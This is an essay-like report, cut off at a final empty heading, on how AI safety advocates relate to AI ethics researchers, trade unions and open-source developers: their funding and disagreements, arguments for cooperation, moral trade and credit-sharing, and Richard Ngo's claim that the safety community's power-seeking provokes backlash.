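# Cooperation and pluralism between AI safety advocates and rival AI communities

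## The groups involved and what they disagree about

AI safety is research and advocacy to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Safety advocates are people and organisations that try to change government policy or company conduct to prevent such harm. Several other groups are also involved in the politics of AI. AI ethics researchers study discrimination and other social harms from systems already in use. Trade unions bargain and lobby over AI's effects on work. Open-source developers build models that anyone can download and change, and many of them oppose rules that would stop them from doing so.

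Some people who work on catastrophic risk think safety advocates should treat the other groups as partners by sharing credit, working together where interests overlap, and avoiding actions that help one group only by taking money, influence or reputation away from another. How reasonable this seems depends a good deal on who the groups are and what they disagree about.

### AI safety and its donors

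The AI safety field grew out of a 1990s mailing list, the Extropians, whose members looked forward to technology remaking humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined as a teenager and wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the institute Yudkowsky founded in 2000, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, first tried to speed up the development of such AI and turned to its dangers only in 2005. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher from the same list, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and brought concern about these dangers to a wide readership with his book *Superintelligence*.

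AI safety advocates worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Human goals are hard to write down exactly, and a system far more capable than people that pursued a slightly wrong version of them might do enormous damage before anyone could correct it. Advocates who hold this view want outside audits, limits on chip exports and technical research on controlling AI. Some want to halt the training of more powerful models.

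Most of the money for AI safety came through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. The movement initially focused on global poverty. Then some of its leading thinkers began to give great weight to people not yet born, and preventing extinction became a higher priority because extinction would mean those people never lived. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces how the movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, went from open scepticism about Yudkowsky's institute in 2012 to a formal AI risk programme in 2016. (Justen's employer takes money from that funder.) Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving and spends mainly the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna.

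One couple's foundation had given $330 million to the field by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, estimates the foundation's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025 and forecasts $1 billion for 2026. The 2025 figure is nearly three quarters of all the funding the bulletin lists for that year, so the foundation has a very large say in which safety organisations exist.

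The same circle has close ties to the companies it worries about. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to their first major investor. The essay *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* points out that three of effective altruism's largest historical funders invested early in Anthropic: Moskovitz, the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, and the since-disgraced crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Holden Karnofsky, who built Open Philanthropy's AI programme, joined Anthropic in January 2025. Campos and Schiff borrow the comparison of environmental activists and oil executives being close friends. These friendships give safety advocates more access to the leading laboratories than any other group has, but they are also the easiest thing for critics to attack.

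### AI ethics

AI ethics covers research and advocacy on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI systems in use. It grew out of computing ethics, critical theory and the social study of science, and took shape in the mid-2010s as researchers documented racial bias in facial recognition and in software that informs prison sentencing. Timnit Gebru, probably its best-known figure, studied bias at Google until her bitter departure in 2020 and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The AI Now Institute and an annual conference on fairness, accountability and transparency gave the field an institutional base.

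AI safety and AI ethics researchers disagree about both facts and values. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) identify the likelihood of out-of-control AI as arguably one of the root disagreements. Safety researchers generally expect that developers will eventually be able to build systems nobody can control, while ethics researchers tend to put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. This affects how urgent each side thinks the problem is and whether it believes the other is arguing in good faith. Bristow and colleagues also find a difference in values that better forecasts would not settle. Safety work mostly seeks to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics work prioritizes those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

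Safety and ethics researchers also look for causes in different places. If a hiring model keeps rejecting women, a safety researcher is likely to see a badly specified objective. An ethics researcher will ask whose past decisions the model learned from, who chose the objective, and whether the rejected applicants had any say. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe this as a contrast between a problem of control and a problem of justice.

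The ethics researchers have done well in policy, at least on paper. Campos and Schiff note that government AI strategies very commonly include large sections on ethical implications, and Justen cites the Biden administration's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as a product of this community. The community's funders are older, general-purpose foundations. In October 2025 ten of these foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. AI Now and DAIR were among nine organisations that received $500,000 each from the initiative in 2026, according to Causeartist's *Humanity AI awards $18M to shape AI for the public good* (2026).

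### Trade unions

Unions are far older and larger than either research field. The AFL-CIO, the main American federation, represents 63 unions and nearly 15 million workers. Members' dues pay for most of unions' work, so unions depend much less on a few rich donors than safety organisations do. Their concern with AI began with scheduling and surveillance software, automated production quotas and the threat of replacement at work. In its statement of principles, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AFL-CIO asks for worker input from the research stage onward and for protections that workers negotiate through collective bargaining.

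Labor unions have the most influence among elected politicians, with whom safety advocates have historically had little. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* (2025) describes the federation and other labor groups working with state legislators across the country on bills to restrict AI at work.

Unions disagree with each other about AI. Electricians, carpenters and plumbers have come to depend on data centers for work. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that data center construction accounted for all of the growth in nonresidential building spending in July 2026, and that building trades unions have fought moratoriums on data centers. In March 2026, a coalition of 14 construction unions announced a partnership with OpenAI. But the president of a union of office workers argued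 in the *Guardian* that labor must unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible. Safety advocates who want to slow AI down will therefore find both allies and opponents among unions.

### Open-source developers

Programmers have shared software openly for decades, on the principle that anyone should be able to read, change and pass on the code. In AI the usual object of sharing is the open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. (The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A developer can release them and still keep the training data private, which is why "open-weight" is the more exact term.)

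This is the loosest of the four groups. It includes hobbyists, academics, start-ups and large companies such as Meta, which began publishing the weights of expensive models in 2023. Training a strong model costs so much that company revenue and venture capital pay for most of the important releases, though volunteers build on them.

These developers fear that safety rules will hand AI to a few incumbents. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen warned of "a cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source rivals (quoted in Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized*, 2023). OpenAI's history shows the opposite fear. Campos and Schiff write that it first intended to share its technology and later changed its mind, at least partly out of concern about what malevolent people might do with it. Safety advocates object to releasing model weights because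 nobody can recall them once they are public, while many open-source developers value public weights for the same reason.

Investors who argue for open-source AI have had powerful allies in Washington. Justen names Andreessen and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, as the leading figures of a pro-acceleration camp that was the strongest in the White House at the end of 2025. Graduate students who fine-tune free models have no such access, but they often benefit from the same lobbying.

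### What they compete for

The oldest complaint about AI safety advocates is the distraction argument, which holds that focusing on existential risk takes attention and money away from harms happening now. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Ethics researchers were among its most passionate critics, objecting that it focused on speculative dangers and neglected harms the industry was already causing.

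The imbalance in research money looks real. The ten foundations' pledge averages $100 million a year, spread over democracy, education, culture, labor and security, while Coefficient Giving alone provided $400 million for AI safety in 2025. The comparison is rough, since those foundations also make other grants, and Bristow and colleagues record that some safety advocates dispute any imbalance. It is also unclear how much funding for one side reduces funding for the other. Moskovitz and Tuna would probably not have given their money to DAIR had they never heard of existential risk, and the Ford Foundation was not going to fund Yudkowsky. The two sides compete more directly for students, because a student who joins one field is usually lost to the other.

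Policy meetings have few seats, so people who aren't there have to hope that someone who is will raise their concerns. When Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, convened his AI Insight Forum in 2023, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers attended and said in a union statement that she was there for educators, other workers and families.

The groups also disagree about what "safety" means. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) likened the word to "election integrity", a phrase everyone supports but defines differently. When the AFL-CIO calls for "worker-centered AI safety", it means protection from employers' systems. One of its state leaders has called unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity", using "existential" much more broadly than Bostrom did. Ethics researchers object that if "safety" refers only to extinction,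 the harm a biased policing tool does to people no longer counts as a safety matter. The AFL-CIO cites a figure of 80% of Americans who want strong government rules on AI safety and data security, and whichever group settles the meaning of "AI safety" can claim their support.

### Common ground and internal splits

All four groups include people who distrust unchecked AI companies. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics and safety researchers both believe that technology companies usually do not take ethics and responsibility seriously, and both want robust regulation and support many of the same proposals. The AFL-CIO complains of a multimillion-dollar industry lobbying campaign against guardrails. Open-source developers distrust the concentration of AI in a few closed laboratories, but their agreement with the other groups is limited because they prefer wider access as the remedy and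 because some of the largest publishers of open weights are themselves giant AI companies.

The groups also overlap in their members and their language. An AFT resolution on AI takes up discrimination, racial justice and corporate accountability, which are staple subjects of AI ethics. In September 2026 the union's president, Weingarten, said that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", as VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'* reports. The union also works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers in AI. AlgorithmWatch, an ethics-minded German group, wants the debate to move from superintelligence to accountability, but in its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), it also says that it takes long-term risks seriously. The groups overlap less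 in research, where more than four in five co-authorships in Roytburg and Miller's data are within safety or within ethics.

Safety advocates disagree with each other about as fiercely as they do with outsiders, most often about Anthropic. People close to Yudkowsky consider it hypocritical for building the technology it warns about, while many around Coefficient Giving see it as a cautious company that can set standards for the rest. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and that humanists should take the lead. "The safety community" is therefore a convenient but slightly misleading label, as are the labels for the other three groups.

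### Why conduct matters more now

When AI safety was a mailing list and a small institute, it mattered little to outsiders, such as ethics researchers, whether its members were generous or dismissive. It matters more now because the field has money and influence in government. A funder that expects to give away $1 billion in a year can decide which lines of research survive. Paul Christiano, a central figure in the field, became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The essay *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now say simply that they work on AI safety, and who are building organisations and political alliances on a scale that a niche philosophy could not support.

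Safety advocates' power has limits. Justen wrote at the end of 2025 that neither safety nor ethics people held positions of power in the White House, which frequently targeted both groups. But safety advocates' large budget and partial access let them shut others out in ways that a powerless group cannot, and they have more to lose if those others come to resent them. This raises the questions of whether safety advocates have practiced the cooperation that some of them preached over the past few years, and whether failing to do so hurt them politically.

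## What it means for safety advocates to be cooperative

Vinding (2020), in *Why altruists should be cooperative*, divides cooperativeness into common decency and a willingness to compromise with people who hold different values. The two go together because people rarely bargain well with someone who has just insulted them. Safety advocates who deal with ethics researchers, unions and open-source developers need a finer division, since they can behave well in one respect and badly in another. For them, being cooperative means considering other groups' aims, sharing credit, building coalitions, and refraining from zero-sum tactics.

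### The four demands

An advocate considers another group's aims if she finds out what the group wants, works out how her plan would affect it, and is willing to change the plan because of what she learns. Politeness is not enough, since a safety organisation could write a courteous letter to open-source developers about a bill that would put them out of business. She does not have to agree with the group. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that compromise makes sense even with factions whose goals one finds unappealing or slightly alarming. The philosophical article *Considerateness differentiated* similarly distinguishes an agreeable social manner from moral sensitivity, and considering another group's aims requires moral sensitivity.

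Sharing credit means publicly naming the people whose ideas or work one has used, roughly in proportion to what they contributed, and where it will benefit them. A line in the acknowledgements does little for an ethics researcher if the press release and the testimony leave her out. Sharing credit usually requires more than honesty does. Tench (2017), in *The extraordinary value of ordinary norms*, sets a high bar for honesty and counts a true statement as dishonest if people are likely to misinterpret it. By that standard, "our proposal" may be dishonest when somebody else drafted half of it. But an advocate who describes the proposal accurately without mentioning where it came from may meet even this standard, though she has failed to share credit.

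Groups form a coalition when they work together for something they all want and each has a say in what they ask for. Adding a union's logo to a letter it had no chance to change is token inclusion. Coalition members can have different reasons for wanting a measure, and they don't always have to compromise. For example, a union and a safety group that both want protection for whistleblowers can campaign for it without either giving anything up. They have to compromise when a bill can include only some of what they want.

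A tactic is zero-sum if one group's gain comes entirely at another's expense. Suppose a funder moves a grant from an ethics group to a safety group. If the safety group won it by doing better research, the ethics group still loses, but the world has gained some research. Winning the grant by spreading the word that ethics researchers are unserious is zero-sum, because it takes money from the ethics group without producing anything else.

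### Why a small slight can cost a lot

*Considering Considerateness* (2017), by Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt, makes the argument that later writers on the subject rely on most. They wrote it for effective altruists in general, well before AI safety had its present money and influence. They define a considerate person as someone who is notably guided by how other people want her to treat them (reprinted by Giving Compass).

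Schubert and colleagues argue that being friendly or reliable usually does the other person a small amount of good. It also usually takes little effort, as in Ullmann-Margalit's example of holding a shop door so that it does not slam in a stranger's face (*Considerateness*, 2011). The indirect effects are larger. Other people come to trust someone who behaves this way, and the behaviour strengthens a culture in which people help each other, so one act can improve many later dealings. Both effects grow when the person belongs to a community trying to do something important. Colleagues trust each other more, and outsiders think better of the whole community. Rudeness can likewise damage trust and the whole community's reputation. Schubert and colleagues conclude that do-gooders may need to be considerably more considerate than ordinary morality requires.

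*Doing good together*, a guide by the effective altruism careers organisation 80,000 Hours, divides these effects into four kinds: effects on a person's own reputation within the community, trust among its members, the community's reputation outside, and trust in society at large. A selfish person would care only about the first, but someone who wants the community to succeed has reason to consider all four.

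The numbers in this example are invented. A safety advocate takes sole credit for an auditing proposal that an ethics group largely drafted. The publicity gets her meetings that would otherwise have taken her 20 hours to arrange. The ethics group finds out and tells its friends. She has 400 colleagues in AI safety, and over the next year each of them spends an extra six minutes reassuring someone who has heard the story. None of them would notice six minutes, but together they lose 40 hours, twice what she gained.

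More generally, if she gains *g* hours, each of *N* colleagues loses *c* hours, and the story gets out with probability *p*, the community can expect to lose more than she gains when

*p* × *N* × *c* > *g*.

In the example, the expected loss equals the gain from taking the credit when *p* is one half. If she puts the chance of discovery at one in four, the expected loss falls to 10 hours, which is less than she gains by taking the credit. An argument from reputation therefore does little to protect people whose contributions nobody is likely to trace, such as a junior researcher whose unpublished memo somebody borrowed.

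The multiplication by 400 is also doubtful. An ethics researcher who knows fifty safety researchers will probably treat one bad experience as an exception, so the loss per colleague would shrink as the community grows. The argument works best where outsiders know only one or two members and judge the rest by them. AI safety and AI ethics seem to be in roughly that position, since Roytburg and Miller found that the two sides rarely write papers together.

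Nobody has measured the size of these effects for AI safety, and 80,000 Hours admits that questions about coordination have had little study. Its guide also recommends helping other communities less than one's own, because their aims differ more from one's own. That ranking may be wrong for safety advocates, at least for reputation, because their colleagues mostly trust them already, while a union official who has never met a safety advocate may not.

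### Bargaining with people who want something else

Even groups that care nothing for their reputation can gain from cooperating. Tomasik imagines two ideologies racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even at the cost of most habitats. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each can expect 50 from fighting. Under a compromise, the welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that the ecologists would miss least, and keep the big, majestic species and some examples of everything else. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists would find this about 60% as good as total victory, so both sides would get about 60 for certain.

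Both sides can gain from a compromise when each gives up what it values least. In negotiations over an AI bill, for example, a safety group might care most about tests for dangerous capabilities, and an ethics group might care most about a right to appeal automated decisions. Each could drop its minor clauses to make room for the other's main one.

This doesn't work for everyone. Tomasik describes an agent who values resources in proportion to the square of their amount. If *M* is the total, a guaranteed half is worth *M*²/4 to this agent and a 50% chance of everything is worth *M*²/2, so it prefers to gamble. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, but some safety advocates may resemble them. A person who believes that only a complete halt to training more powerful models would prevent extinction will see little value in a partial halt, and will think most compromises only delay defeat.

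Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, uses the title phrase for exchanges that are possible only because the parties have different moral views. In one example, Victoria, a vegetarian, agrees to give 1% of her income to fight global poverty if her friend Paul stops eating meat. Both think the deal makes the world better. In another, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they instead give all $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both like.

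The gun deal can still make sense when the two donors disagree about whose lobbyists are more effective. Suppose each thinks their own lobbyists are twice as effective as the other's. Then $1,000 of lobbying on each side is worth as much to each donor as $500 for their own side alone. Trading would send $2,000 to Oxfam instead, so they should still trade as long as a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own lobbyists. By the same reasoning, a safety group and an open-source association about to spend equal sums on opposite sides of a bill could instead put the money into security research that both want.

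Trades between opposing sides are surprisingly rare. Ord describes Repledge.com, a site from before the 2012 American election that would have matched donations to Republicans against donations to Democrats and sent the money to charity. It closed before making any trades, probably because of unresolved legal questions. Tomasik suspects that each side overrates its own campaign, and mentions a suggestion that political donors may care more about showing their allegiance than about changing policy.

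Trust is a further obstacle. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping to his diet and that he would not have given up meat anyway. Ord calls the first factual trust and the second counterfactual trust, which he thinks is much harder to secure. If an ethics group offers to back compute reporting in return for help with a bias bill, the safety group can check that the endorsement appeared, but not whether the ethics group would have endorsed the measure anyway. Legislators often trade votes, and it probably helps that the votes are public and soon over. Advocates will likely do best with bargains that are also public and brief, such as a joint submission with a deadline.

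A deal between two groups can be bad for a third. Safety and ethics groups might agree on a licensing scheme that suits them both but burdens open-source developers. Ord accepts that moral trade can harm outsiders in this way, though he expects the benefits to outweigh the harm if people of all views take part.

### Candor, exploitation and motive

People who try to be considerate may stop telling each other the truth. When the Schubert paper appeared on an online forum for effective altruists, a commenter warned of "weaponised requests for niceness", in which people attack others over small mistakes, or threaten to leave, in the name of kinder norms. Schubert later said on the Clearer Thinking podcast, in the episode *EA Efficacy and Community Norms* (2021), that effective altruists are sometimes so keen to appear open-minded that they take outside criticism more seriously than it deserves.

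A safety advocate can take seriously an ethics researcher's aim of protecting people from biased policing software and still say that the researcher's case against catastrophic risk is weak. Bristow and colleagues report that many on the safety side think it is. But the advocate has to find out what the case is first, and criticize it without contempt.

Another commenter worried that "meekness" would stop considerate people from bothering the busy and important, so that only inconsiderate people would get their help. A reply pointed out that people often like having the chance to help. Likewise, a safety group that never approaches a union for fear of annoying it may think it is being tactful, even though the union has never heard from it.

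The more serious worry is that others will exploit cooperative advocates. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs to play this game repeatedly. The highest-scoring program, tit for tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's last move. Axelrod concluded that players should be "nice", meaning they never betray first, and "provocable", meaning they answer betrayal in kind. 80,000 Hours accordingly recommends being more helpful than usual, but being ready to withhold help from people who repeatedly fail to cooperate. Tomasik likewise suggests offering compromise first and withdrawing it for a while if the other side doesn't respond.

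Tit for tat works badly between whole movements, though, because a field like AI ethics doesn't act as a single player. One researcher may post an insult in a dispute that several hundred others have never heard of. A safety organisation that responded by shunning the field would punish people who might have worked with it, and give them a grievance of their own. Even in Axelrod's game, two programs can get stuck in endless retaliation, and later researchers found that forgiving the first offence sometimes works better. It seems wiser for safety advocates to respond only to the person or organisation responsible, and only by withdrawing help. Declining to co-sign someone's letter is not a zero-sum tactic, but complaining to their funder probably is.

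People may also reasonably distrust cooperation that is only strategic. Nearly all the reasons so far concern what safety advocates stand to gain, as does the AI researcher Richard Ngo's warning that groups which gather power provoke a backlash. Ord, who is sympathetic to moral trade, recognizes that most theories that judge acts purely by their results will recommend breaking a deal if nobody can enforce it and breaking it would not harm one's reputation. Someone who thinks it simply wrong to break a promise is a safer partner. Ethics researchers who know how much of AI safety grew out of a movement fond of calculating consequences might reasonably ask whether safety advocates would keep cooperating if they came to expect better results from stopping.

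Ord answers that people who act well for poor reasons still do some good and, as Aristotle thought, may acquire better reasons through practice. This answer is good enough for a joint letter on a single bill, but it is less reassuring in a long partnership, where one side will eventually have a chance to abandon the other without being seen.

Strategic cooperation also gives weak groups very little. Tomasik concedes that the side more likely to win a fight gets more of what it wants in a bargain. On that basis, a safety movement with several times as much money as AI ethics would have reason to make only modest concessions to it. Pluralism requires more, because it means accepting that groups with different values have a rightful say in how societies govern AI, whether or not they could win a fight over it. Safety advocates can therefore be cooperative without being pluralists, though their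 partners will probably notice the difference when one of them has nothing left to offer.

### The missing rule about credit

Less has been written about credit than about the other three demands. Tench's 2017 essay comes closest to an early statement of it. She advises effective altruists to "give credit where it is due", so that people who help others can be confident of being recognised. The advice is one sentence in a passage on helping people, and it does not mention AI. 80,000 Hours also discusses credit, but in the sense of working out how much good each person in a community has caused, rather than thanking them in public.

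Calls for AI safety and AI ethics to work together are easier to find. *We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay from around the release of GPT-4, names several earlier ones, by Baum, by Prunkl and Whittlestone, by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, and by Stix and Maas. The essay goes further than most of them, urging a broad political coalition against the unaccountable power of AI companies. It also tells safety readers that ethics researchers had been "broadly correct" in seeing the concentration of power in a few companies as the core of the problem. It does not propose that safety advocates make a practice of such acknowledgements.

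The need to recognize other communities' work comes up mainly as a complaint from those communities. Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers feel safety researchers disregard their expertise, and that people who spent careers on algorithmic harms struggled for attention while some in the safety community gloated over their own press coverage. The safety movement wrote at length about honesty, humility and helpfulness, but it seems fair to say that it gave little thought to crediting others. Safety advocates had not all agreed to a rule about credit, so it would be unfair to accuse them of breaking one.

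### Three hard cases

Suppose a union and a safety group are campaigning together, and the union announces that an AI system has eliminated 10,000 jobs. The safety group knows that the study behind the figure found far fewer losses. Staying silent would be friendly to the union, but it would make the safety group partly responsible for the error. Tench recalls that the founders of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, once promoted it online without revealing who they were. When people found out, GiveWell limited the damage only by disclosing everything and apologising. A coalition that leaves a false figure uncorrected runs a similar risk.

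The safety group should be considerate and tell the union privately that its figure is wrong, so that the union can correct it. If the union refuses, or if legislators vote tomorrow, the safety group should correct the figure in public and repeat its support for the measure. This may hurt the union's reputation, but it isn't a zero-sum tactic, because legislators get a more accurate figure. The safety group can check its motives by asking whether it would have corrected another safety group just as promptly.

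Suppose a safety researcher proposes that outsiders inspect AI models before release. She got the idea from ethics researchers' work on bias audits but does not cite them. Even if everything in her paper is true and she is pleasant to ethics researchers, she has failed to share credit. If she came up with the idea independently, she has done nothing wrong, but she should cite the earlier work once someone shows it to her. Since the two fields read each other so little, she should probably have looked for earlier work before calling the idea new. An ethics researcher who thinks talk of extinction is harmful may not want to be credited with inspiring a paper about it. The safety researcher should still cite her work, because a citation records where the idea came from, but should ask before naming the ethics researcher in a press release as though she were an ally.

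Finally, suppose a safety group and an ethics group apply for a grant that only one can have. They can still be cooperative in how they compete. Each can make the best case for its own work, and if the funder asks about the other group, it can give an honest answer that includes that group's strengths. It should not volunteer gossip about its rival's competence. The groups might also apply together if they have a project that both think is worth doing. Secretly agreeing to take turns would be cooperative between the groups, but they should not do it because it would deprive the funder of a choice between them.

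## The argument that seeking power provokes backlash

A group can be courteous, honest and generous with credit and still alarm other people by becoming powerful. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) argues that the safety community seeks power more than most advocacy groups do, that the world resists groups that seek power, and that strategies which depend on power will become riskier as AI becomes more important. Richard Ngo, who had worked on safety at DeepMind and was at OpenAI when he wrote the short essay in July 2024, said he mainly wanted to make people aware of the pattern and cared less about promoting any particular response.

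### The three premises

Ngo uses "structural power-seeking" to mean a tendency to act in ways that significantly increase one's power, whatever the motive. Outsiders can see that a group has gained money more easily than they can see whether it wants the money to prevent extinction or for its own comfort. His examples are raising large sums, gaining influence in governments and companies, trying to control how AI systems get their values, favouring people who worry about AI risk when hiring and awarding grants, withholding research and model weights, and recruiting students, including some in high school.

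Every advocacy group does some of these things. Ngo thinks the safety community does more of them because its members tend to judge actions by their results, and people who work backwards from a result usually find that power would help. Many also believe the rest of the world will act too late, so they feel they need a central plan. The community has also concentrated on elites with similar motives, partly because it is young and the risks are abstract. In the comments, he added its rapid growth as another reason.

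The second premise is that people resist what look like bids for power even when the stated reasons are good. Ngo considers this a sensible habit, since people who want power can often invent a justification afterwards. He cites criticism of billionaire philanthropy and of companies for not releasing their models, conspiratorial journalism about AI safety, AI ethics researchers' question about "whose values" AI would follow, and the rise of an accelerationist movement around open-source AI. He doesn't think advocates should always avoid backlash, because bad publicity often does less harm than people fear and avoiding it can do more harm than enduring it. But reputational damage accumulates, and an "us vs them" mentality makes it harder for either side to think clearly.

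Ngo's third premise is that the *variance* of power-seeking strategies will grow, so they could bring greater success or worse failure. People who took advanced AI seriously early could invest money, time and contacts that would later bring them much more power. Safety advocates had already helped to found three leading laboratories. But once others see that control over AI is an important kind of power, people who are very skilled at power struggles will compete for it, and a community of researchers may not do well against them.

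### Legitimacy, competence and the urge to control

Ngo recommends work that outsiders will accept as legitimate, such as informing the public and designing ways to stop AI from concentrating power. He also recommends caring more about whether decision-makers are competent and less about whether they already worry about AI risk. He expects capable people to notice the danger themselves as AI improves.

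Ngo's last recommendation, added in an edit and described as possibly the most important, is that advocates stop believing it is their job to "ensure" a good outcome. Advocates who believe this have to worry about everyone who might spoil the plan, and will be tempted to control them. Those people resist, the advocates become more worried and seek more control, and the resistance grows. Ngo recommends instead that advocates make contributions that improve the odds *if* the wider world cooperates.

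Some invented numbers show when this loop would run away. Suppose each attempt at control provokes *a* units of backlash, and each unit of backlash frightens advocates into *b* further attempts. The number of attempts is then multiplied by *a* × *b* in every round, so the loop grows if

*a* × *b* > 1.

If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0.4, each round is four fifths the size of the last and the conflict dies down. If *b* rises to 0.6, each round is a fifth larger than the last. Ngo's advice about "ensuring" would lower *b*, because people who never took responsibility for the whole outcome have less reason to respond to a setback by seeking more control. He gives no evidence about the size of either number, and says only that advocates might get stuck in the loop. They might also respond to backlash by compromising or giving up.

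### Is the safety community unusual?

A commenter asked Ngo whether he was sure that the Sierra Club, the Fabian Society or the Mont Pelerin Society sought power any less. The Fabians set out to bring socialism to Britain through its institutions, and the Mont Pelerin Society spread free-market ideas among intellectuals, so both sought influence. Ngo replied that he had written "most other advocacy groups", that he wasn't sure, and that movements differ in too many ways for comparing two of them to settle much.

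That is a fair reply, but it still supports the premise with traits such as urgency, which explain why a community might seek power but don't show that it seeks more than others do. A better test would compare several movements at a similar age on the same measures: money raised per member, former staff in government, jobs open only to people who share the cause, and proposed laws that would give the movement's own experts a say. Another commenter asked for a rigorous comparison with the climate movement, but nobody in the discussion supplied one. AI safety would probably score high on money per member, given how few people work in it and how much one foundation gives, but its scores on the other measures are hard to guess.

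The definition is also broad. One commenter imagined Bob telling Alice that going to a networking event in the hope of finding a job in housing policy is a power-seeking move. Ngo's word "significantly" probably excludes Alice, but the threshold is unclear. Ngo also counts most proposals for AI safety regulation as structurally power-seeking because they would let safety people decide which models companies may release. That would be true of a licensing agency staffed by safety researchers, but much less true of a liability law applied by ordinary judges. Another commenter argued that asking the US government to stop dangerous AI hardly makes the person asking more powerful.

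Some readers denied that there was a single community to accuse. A defender of Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Open Philanthropy would not fund it. Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian telling a Muslim neighbour that he shares no power base with the Baptists. The two denominations do differ, but the neighbour sees people who attend each other's churches and campaign for many of the same laws. The comparison explains why outsiders lump safety groups together, but it is not evidence that the groups act together. A cautious organisation can also do little about backlash that a bolder one has provoked.

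### What are people reacting to?

The critics Ngo lists have different interests. Some companies and investors profit from releasing models or avoiding regulation. AI ethics researchers and most critics of billionaire philanthropy have no sales at stake, so commercial interest doesn't explain their hostility well.

The cost of regulation explains industry lobbying better than power-seeking by safety advocates does. One commenter argued that the backlash against environmentalism was largely inevitable because environmentalists want polluters to pay for the damage they do, and nobody likes new costs. By the same reasoning, companies would lobby against an expensive AI safety law even if the movement proposing it were poor and modest. Commenters disagreed about whether safety advocates had provoked accelerationists. Some thought they had, by attacking open-source AI, while others thought that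 people who want the fastest possible progress would have opposed any serious regulation.

Disclosing who funds a group, or giving outsiders seats on its board, might reassure an ethics researcher who fears that a few rich people will choose everyone's values, but it would do little to reassure a company that expects the bill to cost it money.

Almost any attempt to change the world attracts critics, so a list of critics can't show what provoked them. One commenter joked that Ngo would next write about society's defences against people who focus on legitimacy, starting with public criticism of those who try to persuade the public. It would be more informative to compare how much resistance similar proposals met when they came from powerful groups and from weak ones.

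Leicht, an observer of Washington politics, offers some support for Ngo, warning in *The Flood* that money galvanises opponents and raises suspicion when it enters AI politics too narrowly and visibly. Leicht recommends spreading it across a wider field and reaching candidates of all kinds, so the concern is more about who receives the money than how much there is.

Even where backlash follows, it may not stop the group that provoked it. Ngo says that AI companies are strongly power-seeking too, and that this is a large part of why society distrusts them. Yet they have kept growing. Two years later, Ngo's *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) quoted an estimate that capital spending by five technology companies exceeded global investment in oil and natural gas production. The companies can withstand unpopularity because they have customers and revenue. Safety advocates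 depend more on persuading officials and voters, so the same hostility might harm them more.

### Advice from an OpenAI employee

The essay did not at first mention that Ngo worked for OpenAI, and he added a disclaimer after commenters complained. One of them thought he was sincere but compared him to a tobacco company employee advising people who worry about smoking. OpenAI would probably benefit from a weaker safety movement. Another wrote that OpenAI was trying to gain far more power than any company ever had, and that much of the behaviour Ngo called power-seeking was people trying to stop him and his colleagues.

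The commenters also thought it was hard to tell cooperating with others from advocating only what big companies find comfortable. The essay gives little help with this, since it doesn't distinguish between cooperating with weaker groups and cooperating with stronger ones. A safety group is being cooperative if it changes a proposed testing rule after asking open-source developers how the rule would affect them, but timid if it drops the rule because a laboratory might stop inviting it to meetings.

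Ngo later accepted much of this criticism. In *Pragmatism and Pessimization*, written after he had left OpenAI, he recalled downvoting a post that questioned the community's silence about AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. He was horrified at how "sycophantic" he had been. But he also repeated his warning about the safety community's pursuit of power in harsher terms, which suggests that his employer was not the main reason he believed it.

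### Would politeness prevent polarization?

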